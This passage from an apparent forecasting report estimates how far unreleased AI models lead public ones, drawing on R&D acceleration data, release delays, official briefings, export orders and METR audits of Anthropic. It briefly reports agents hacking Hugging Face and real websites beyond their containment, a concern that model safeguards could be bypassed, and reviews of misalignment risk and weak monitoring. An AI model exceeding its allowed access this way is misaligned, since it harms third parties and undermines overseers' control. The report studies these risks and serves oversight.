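One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose someone spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on normal work and uses AI in the other 10 to build data dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. They have done 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so AI has tripled their speed. But if the dashboards are only as useful as 20 hours of normal work, the value of the week's work has risen by just a quarter.

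Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the public output of two, and judged that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 percent of people replied to METR's emails, so those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

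Surveys inside labs have similar problems and are often smaller. Fewer than 20 people answered Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report found that the company had counted one missing response as negative, which matters in a sample that small. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview, after a median twofold gain with Opus 4.6. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought the true gain was about 1.6 times.

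Counts of finished work avoid the problem of self-reporting, but someone still has to convert them into research output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If each unit of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double useful output, because the other work would fill the whole day. Researchers would have no reason to write 8 times as much code. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that extra code can partly replace other work, for instance by letting researchers test more ideas. In a standard economic model of such replacement, 8 times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times, the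 output.

The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, but AI often writes longer code than a person would. If half of the extra lines were unnecessary, the same model would give an estimate of 2.1 times. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much faster models are improving. METR staff worked inside the company for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it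 would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the details.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't check these judgments well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate of AI's effect on its research was also just below 2. METR relied on Anthropic's data, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

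Anthropic's figures fall in the same order as those in the bottleneck example, with 8 times the code, 4 times the productivity by researchers' own account, and models that improve about twice as fast. They come from different months, so the comparison is rough. They are also hard to explain for those who thought the staff were exaggerating. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling, it alone made models improve 1.8 times as fast. That is more than Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times for researchers' productivity, but productivity should have risen more than the pace of improvement if compute is also a bottleneck. Either productivity rose a good deal between the spring and October, Greenblatt's estimate was too low, or scores on well-specified tasks overstate how much faster the models are improving.

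## How far ahead of public models are unreleased ones?

If a lab's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, its unreleased models should be further ahead of its public ones even if it releases them as promptly as ever. The speed of progress links the internal-public gap in months to the gap in capability points:

gap in points = points gained per year × delay in months ÷ 12

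The table applies this to two growth rates on the ECI scale. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year until early 2026, on the company's own version of the index.

| Delay before release | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 3 months | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 15 points |

For a lab that always waits three months, the gap would double from 3.8 to 7.5 points, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lab would have to halve the delay to keep the gap in points constant.

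These figures are averages, and the gap on a given day can be quite different. Suppose a lab finishes a model every three months and its staff use each one for two months before release. The public then has the lab's best model for one month after each release and is one model behind for the next two. At 15 points a year, the gap is zero for a third of the time and 3.8 points for the rest, which averages 2.5.

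An "internal" model also isn't necessarily "unreleased". Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the lab uses it for tasks such as research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. So a report that a lab relies heavily on an internally deployed model doesn't show that the model is better than the models the public has.

### Known delays

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gives dates for two older models in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* METR (2026) published observations, dated 23 September 2026, about an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

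| Model | Start of the count | End of the count | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | First reports of the project, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | Gold-medal result, July 2025 | Still unreleased on 28 August 2025 | More than 1 month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First widespread internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement and release to a few partners, 7 April 2026 | 1.4 months |
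| Claude Mythos Preview | First widespread internal use, 24 February 2026 | Release of Fable 5, a similar model for general use, 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Pause in its training, 20 July 2026 | Release, 3 September 2026 | At least 1.5 months |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's observations, 23 September 2026 | Release, 9 November 2026 | At least 1.5 months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | In internal use by summer 2026 | No release planned | Open-ended |

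The delays are hard to compare because they start at different points. GPT-4's seven months include the post-training that made it a useful assistant, so OpenAI's staff did not have the finished model for all of that time. The count for o1 starts when outsiders first heard of a project called Q*, whose models were probably much weaker then than o1. Mythos Preview's delay would be only 12 days if it were also counted from the first public report. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed the model on 26 March after an accidental data leak.

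Even an insider's statement can leave the delay between training and release unclear. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The delay was therefore between two and nine months, depending partly on which version Amodei meant.

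For most forecasts, the delay is best measured from a model's first internal use, because the lab can benefit from the model from then on. Measured this way, the delay was about six months for GPT-4 and 3.5 months for models like Mythos Preview. Even this overstates how long staff had the full capability, since Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the one partners received in April.

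Delays seem to have shortened since 2023, but two cases are weak evidence. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release, but gives no dates. If a delay of 1.5 to 3.5 months is typical and models gain 15 to 30 points a year, a model on its way to release is about 2 to 9 points ahead of public models.

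### Models that labs do not plan to release

That range leaves out models that never reach the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

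Model 2's lead depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. But on CoBench, an internal research test, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. In this test, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent.

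Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the general skills that a public product needs, which would lower its overall score. If so, the index understates how useful the model is for research. On the other hand, Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview on CoBench, so a higher CoBench score doesn't necessarily mean a better model overall. Anthropic described Model 2 as a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

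Some researchers expect more models to stay internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people clearly addressed what labs would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. One reason not to release such a model, which AI Frontiers also gives, is that selling it would help competitors with their own research. But labs also need revenue, and the interviewees thought news of the models would get out anyway through leaks and boasting.

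A lab could also sell a weaker version of its best model. One interviewee expected labs to keep their largest models in-house and use them to train cheaper ones for customers, a process called distillation. The public would then get regular releases, and the delay for each product might be short, but nobody outside the lab would ever use its best model.

### How much is inside access worth?

Shlegeris estimated what an outsider misses by imagining a choice between a job at a leading AI company, with the private information employees normally get, and a crystal ball that shows everything Shlegeris would know some number of months from now. Shlegeris judged the two equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. The AI company employees Shlegeris asked gave a similar median answer.

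This covers all useful private information, so it is not an estimate of how far ahead unreleased models are. Shlegeris thought the most valuable part was how companies train models to behave safely, followed by knowledge of new models' capabilities and then technical secrets. Shlegeris also hears rumours and talks to AI company staff, so a less well-connected outsider would need a crystal ball that saw further.

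Shlegeris had several reasons for putting the figure so low. Competition was making companies release models soon after testing them. Employees learn little about rival companies and only some of their own company's secrets, though Shlegeris thought a technical employee knew more than half of what a chief executive knows that an outside researcher doesn't. Models with freely downloadable weights were not far behind, and outsiders could learn much from them about how training works. Insiders can also misjudge their own products, as when ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it.

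Shlegeris expected the advantage to shrink at first, as competition shortened delays, and then perhaps to grow much larger. If AI sped up one company's research and put it clearly ahead, that company would face less pressure to release its models and could use them to extend its lead. With faster research, two months of private knowledge would also cover more progress. Shlegeris wrote this after Mythos Preview was announced but before the news of Model 2. That news suggests the advantage may already have begun to grow, but the evidence is weak because Model 2 is an exploratory model with a lead of 1.5 points.

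### Reading a break in the trend

Outsiders can look for hidden progress in the scores of the models they see. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it placed the model on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The AECI combines results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so a model can get a score without taking every test.

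Mythos Preview scored well above the previous trend. Anthropic measured the change by fitting one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then comparing the slopes.

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

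The two results differ so much because they depend on very few models. If the break is placed at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it, so its score alone determines the new growth rate. That score was imprecise because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic's 95 percent range for the similar Mythos 5 was 9 points wide.

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months of growth at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. If its score was 3 points too high, the lead was only two and a half months. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity tasks, so the lead varied by subject.

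This small number of data points could support the claim that one model was unusually good for its date, but could not show whether progress had sped up. After a one-time jump, later models would follow a line parallel to the old one but higher. If growth had sped up, they would move increasingly far above the old line. In the three months after June 2026, a return to the old rate would have added about 3 points, while the two faster rates would have added 7 and 17.

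Anthropic's score rose from 159.5 for Mythos 5 in June to 162.0 for Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably raised the trend once without permanently speeding it up. The ranges around the two scores overlap almost completely, so the data are much stronger evidence against the 4.28-fold increase than against the 1.86-fold one.

The next model may change that conclusion. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR's October assessment, which included an early version of Mythos 5.2, found that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Adding a single jump of 5.8 points to a normal year's gain of 13.6 would make growth look only 1.4 times as fast, so a one-time jump probably doesn't explain the whole speedup.

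Shorter delays can also lift public scores above the trend. If a lab cut its delay from four months to one, its next public model would score nearly 4 points above a trend of 15 points a year. A shorter delay can't explain most of Mythos Preview's lead, because Anthropic would have had to cut its delay by five months. Anthropic attributed the lead to advances its researchers made without much help from AI, but said it could not publish the details.

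The same data give a rare measurement of the gap between public and unreleased models. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the general public, which scored only 1 point above the old trend line. The best public Claude model was therefore about 4.5 points behind the one Anthropic's staff and partners were using, equal to about four months of growth at the old rate. Someone who tracked only generally available models would have seen no break in the trend.

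### Results, leaks and incidents

Evidence of what unreleased models can do sometimes appears before anyone can test them. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mills points to hundreds of mathematical results that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce. Each result shows that a model with that ability existed by a certain date. If a public model later does equally well on new problems of similar difficulty, the time between the two dates is an estimate of the delay. The problems must be new because later models may have been trained on the published proofs.

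A remarkable result from an unreleased model doesn't always mean that public models are far behind. A lab can run a model many times on one problem at a cost few customers would pay, so the public version might get the same result with enough computing power. The model may also be close to release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing before release, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If Anthropic had announced these results in October, they would have looked like signs of a hidden model far ahead of public ones, even though the public was only weeks away from using it.

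Leaks can reveal models that a company had no plans to mention. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. This is mostly evidence that a lab has many internal versions at once, so an outsider who hears about "the internal model" from two employees can't assume that they mean the same one.

Incidents are useful evidence because companies don't choose them as advertisements. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems partly because they were capable enough to do so, which gives outsiders some evidence of their hacking ability. But the incident also depended on weak containment. A less capable model with open internet access may cause more trouble than a more capable one without it, so a rise in incidents could mean that models have improved or that labs are giving them more freedom.

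A lack of known incidents is also weak evidence. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic accidentally left internet access open in 141,006 test runs, and that in three cases a model hacked real websites. The company found this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

### Inferring architecture from response times

The speed of a model's answers gives a rough clue to its size. To produce each token, a chip has to read the parameters that the model uses for that token from memory. When a server handles one request at a time, this sets a speed limit:

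tokens per second ≤ bytes read per second ÷ bytes of parameters used per token

Suppose a server's chips can together read 24 trillion bytes a second, and an outsider measures the model's output at 60 tokens a second. The model can use at most 400 billion bytes of parameters per token, or 400 billion parameters if each takes one byte. Its total size could be much larger, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token.

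The result depends on the hardware, which outsiders usually have to guess. A server with twice the memory speed would double the estimate. Developers can exceed the limit by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. A server that handles many requests at once may run well below it.

Generation speed can be an unreliable guide to a model's size. Anthropic sells an optional fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. If the standard speed implied at most 400 billion parameters, the fast mode would imply at most 160 billion for the same model. Fable 5.2 is also up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1, which could be due to a smaller model, newer chips or better software.

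Timing responses is even less useful for unreleased models, since outsiders can time only the models they can use. An early tester could compare the speed of a new model and the public one on the same day. A large difference would be a hint that the lab had changed the architecture, but it would be little evidence of how capable the new model is.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

The most direct public claim about the gap at the end of 2026 is Mills's report for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had models "far more powerful" than their released ones. The report includes no benchmark scores, dates or model names, and it relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources.

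It is strong evidence that better unreleased models existed. The mathematical results also support this, and neither company disputed it in its quoted reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security, which outsiders may later be able to check.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Ordinary delays could easily put a new model 8 points ahead, and that lead might make it seem far more powerful to the people using it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 only 15 days earlier, so some of the sources may have been comparing internal models with an older public one.

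The number of sources is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the sources cited on training new models were outside the companies, and others may have heard about a model from the same colleagues or seen the same internal demonstration.

People can also overestimate a new model at first. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.

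A forecaster might start with a 20 percent chance that the best unreleased model is more than six months ahead of the best public one. If a report like this is twice as likely when the gap is that large as when it is smaller, the probability rises to 33 percent. The ratio of 2 is a judgement, but a much higher ratio would be hard to defend because employees could have said nearly the same things about a three-month gap.

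The report also suggests an upper limit. Mills writes that internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so the report, though alarming, does not describe a hidden superintelligence. To narrow the range further, outsiders would need disclosures like those Charnock and colleagues propose. Labs would report their internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If scores rise 30 points a year, a 90-day-old score would be about 7 points out of date.

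## What can be learned from officials and auditors with inside access?

Some people outside the labs see more than the public does. Companies demonstrate new models to legislators, give government testers access to the models, and let a few auditors read internal documents. Their statements and actions are useful evidence, but forecasters see this evidence only after others have selected, simplified or censored it.

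### From the lab to the public

Anthropic's Mythos models are a typical example of how officials get inside access. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. In May, Anthropic's executives demonstrated Mythos live to the committee's members behind closed doors.

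| Step | What drops out | What comes in |
|---|---|---|
| The lab picks a demonstration | Failed attempts, cost, human help | A clear story |
| An official watches it | Details the official cannot judge | Surprise or alarm |
| Secrecy rules apply | Anything classified or commercially sensitive | Speculation about what is missing |
| The official speaks in public | Facts that do not help the argument | A policy aim |
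| The press repeats it | Dates and conditions | Drama |

Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) quotes two anonymous people familiar with the event. One, a committee aide, said the model could find and reason through software vulnerabilities. But the aide talked mostly about policy, arguing that federal agencies needed access to such models and that America had to protect its lead over China. President Trump was meeting Xi Jinping that week.

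Officials with better access tend to say less publicly. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA), briefed the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos. One of them, Mark Warner, confirmed the briefing to Politico but gave no details. The NSA reportedly had the model itself, so Rudd probably knew far more about it than anyone who had watched a company demonstration. CyberScoop reported that Democrats on the House committee had asked for a classified briefing. They might have learned more from one, but classification would have limited what they could repeat.

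### Andrew Garbarino's reaction

Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, described the demonstration at a public event in late June. The committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) quotes his account. He said that Mythos, on Anthropic's instructions, looked for a security flaw at a bank, used it to drain accounts and then repaired it. He called what the committee saw "scary".

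The News International's *It's scary*, published on 28 June 2026, reports that Garbarino emerged "visibly shaken" from the demonstration. The article reads as if this had just happened, but the demonstration had taken place more than a month earlier.

To judge how strongly Garbarino's alarm suggests that Mythos is exceptional, a forecaster has to compare how likely that alarm would be if it were and if Anthropic had only demonstrated it well. For comparison, the same committee watched a demonstration in April of "jailbroken" AI, meaning models stripped of their safeguards. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) repeated Politico's description of it as chilling. The session was about how extremists use such models, and it frightened people without a breakthrough in capability.

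Suppose a legislator would express alarm 95 percent of the time after seeing an exceptional model and 75 percent of the time after a good demonstration of an ordinary one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a forecaster who had put the chance that Mythos was exceptional at 30 percent should raise it to only 35 percent. If the figures for a security expert, who is harder to impress, were 80 and 20 percent, the ratio would be 4 and the probability would rise from 30 to 63 percent. Garbarino suggested that few members of Congress have that kind of expertise, telling Punchbowl News that 95 percent of colleagues did not understand what was going on in AI.

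The chairman's description is more useful than the alarm, but it leaves out the most important facts. It would be remarkable for a model to break into a well-defended bank without help, but much less so for it to find a flaw planted in a practice system, particularly if it needed many attempts or an older model could do the same. Garbarino's published remarks don't include enough detail to distinguish between these cases.

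Garbarino was right that Mythos was unusual, but someone who knew only that he was frightened could not have been confident of it. Better evidence came from the model's results. Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, that gave attackers full control of a server. Independent programmers can check such a finding, whatever Anthropic's reasons for announcing it. Epoch AI's tests also support the view that the model was unusual, putting Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity.

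### The missile gap

Experienced people with access to secrets can be wrong too. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental missiles. According to a secret National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. These were estimates of what Soviet industry was able to build, but people who passed them on often treated them as forecasts of what it would build.

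Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, heard even higher figures from his former aide Thomas Lanphier. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and stood to gain from a larger missile programme. Symington took the figures to President Eisenhower, newspapers printed similar ones, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

Eisenhower had good reason to doubt claims of a Soviet lead in missiles, because U-2 spy planes had found few signs of missile sites. But the flights were secret, so for years he could not cite this evidence in public. The planes had also covered only part of the Soviet Union, which let the Air Force argue that the missiles were elsewhere.

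In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that there were 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September, they had used better satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four.

Briefings about AI can go wrong in the same ways. An official may hear what a model could do under ideal conditions and then say that the model does it. The company giving the briefing may sell the defence against the danger it describes, and people who know a claim is wrong may not be free to correct it. But forecasters should learn of some mistakes sooner than the public of 1960 did, because labs release many of their models within months.

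### The export-control order of 12 June

Garbarino lost nothing by sounding alarmed, but official acts can have much greater consequences. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which normally limit sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored them on 1 July.

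The order disrupted a leading American company and was hard to reconcile with the administration's policy. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on AI testing that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Officials who act against their stated policy usually have a strong reason, but several could explain the later order, and they have very different implications for hidden capabilities.

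The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the government apparently acted on another company's warning that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software vulnerabilities. If so, the order was mainly evidence of a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. Outsiders had known since April that Mythos was good at hacking, and the order revealed little about models that Anthropic had not released.

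The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute motivated the June order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is highly critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but argues that the administration's record of retaliation leaves little reason to assume it was.

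Officials may also have been improvising. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. If so, a single tip could have led officials to issue a drastic order that a more settled process would have avoided.

Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, though OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Defense Department and had no comparable quarrel with it. A grudge against Anthropic therefore can't explain both actions, but it could still explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request. Evidence that Anthropic had repaired a specific flaw before 1 July would strengthen the security explanation, while evidence that it had made concessions on military contracts would weaken it.

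### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad release.

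The government may have found something worrying in GPT-5.6, but it may also have wanted to try out its new review process on whichever major model came next. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to any request because it had just seen Anthropic lose access to its own market. Some companies might welcome a restricted launch because it makes a product look powerful, but OpenAI was giving up sales and complaining about the restriction.

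The quick approval is more consistent with a routine review than with serious alarm. The executive order provides for government access up to 30 days before a wider release, and 12 days is well within that limit. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

As reviews become routine, a limited release reveals less about the model. Suppose the government would request a limited release for 90 percent of exceptionally dangerous models. If it requested one for only 5 percent of other models, a request would have a likelihood ratio of 18. If it requested one for 80 percent of other models, the ratio would be about 1.1. An unusually long delay could still be informative, but only to someone who knew how long reviews usually delay a release.

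Outsiders don't know how often the government makes such requests, because it has not published the rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still withholding the details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

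Some of this secrecy is defensible. The tests are classified, and describing them might show an adversary which attacks the government fears or help a company train its model to pass. But secrecy also lets officials treat companies differently without explaining why. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme is really compulsory approval, and the Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, agrees.

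| Act | If the model was the reason | If something else was the reason | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Officials thought that users could get past the safeguards | The Pentagon dispute, or a hasty response to a tip | What changed before 1 July |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Tests found a dangerous ability | A trial of the new process; OpenAI's fear of an order | Whether later models got the same treatment |
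| Withholding the framework | Publication would expose tests or weaknesses | Officials wanted a free hand | A redacted version, or court filings |

Government reviews can also widen the gap between a lab's internal and public models. If a review delayed a release by a full 30 days, the gap would grow by 1.2 to 2.5 ECI points for a lab whose models gain 15 to 30 points a year. The true effect is probably smaller, because a company can finish its own safety tests during the review.

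Some agencies can learn more from testing than others. The order assigns testing to the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI. In May, CISA reportedly did not have full access to Mythos. A statement that "the government" has tested a model is more informative if the NSA did the testing.

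### Reports required by law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use.

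| Information | Who sees it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer's general framework, with redactions |
| Model documentation under the EU code | The European AI Office | A summary at most |
| Results of federal testing before release | The testing agencies and the developer | Release dates and occasional remarks |
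| A developer's full risk report | Its staff and chosen reviewers | A redacted version |

These laws require developers to describe a plan and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and RAISE set no minimum standard for the plan. A developer can therefore comply easily by writing a vague one. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has complained that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

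Delaney and colleagues propose fuller reports, which a developer would write whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Each report would describe the means, motive and opportunity for AI systems to misbehave on their own and for employees to misuse them. The evidence would include benchmark results and measures of how much AI contributes to real research, two of the things forecasters most want to know.

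Even these reports would leave the public without some of the best data. One proposed measure is how much more an internal model helps someone do harm than public models do, which bears directly on the gap between the two. But it belongs to the part about dangerous employees, which Delaney and colleagues recommend sending to regulators in a confidential annex because it could also guide a malicious insider. If developers had to announce each new report, forecasters could still learn when a lab had started using a substantially better model, even without access to the report.

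### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Auditors have more time and expertise than most legislators, and they can read documents that demonstrations leave out. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most detailed public example. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Three METR researchers then read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report.

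In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low in July, mainly because they judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

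The reviewers' verdict is some evidence against a hidden model with extreme abilities, since Anthropic's report covered the unreleased Model 2. But the reviewers relied only on that report, so if Anthropic had underestimated its models, the reviewers might have repeated the error. Their verdict and Anthropic's should therefore count as little more than one source on capability.

The reviewers saw material that the public could not, including examples left out of Anthropic's public report that made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, a company with a veto could block an unfavourable review without the public hearing of it, so a count of favourable reviews may be misleading.

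METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not ask to try the models for this study, so they still depended on Anthropic's measurements.

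In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

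Bot Mutiny reports that METR could list the kinds of key evidence Anthropic had redacted, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe the evidence itself. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible because a rival could use such details. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies seem more willing to let auditors discuss safety problems than the speed of research, which forecasters need to know.

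Anthropic also worded its estimate differently in the private and public versions. In public, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

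The private material was more concerning than the public version on both monitoring and research speed. Two cases from one company do not justify correcting public claims in general, but they are a reason to treat a public "less than 2" as possibly very close to 2.

METR's independence has limits. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, which makes its agreement with Anthropic on other points more credible.

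### Auditors under the White House accord

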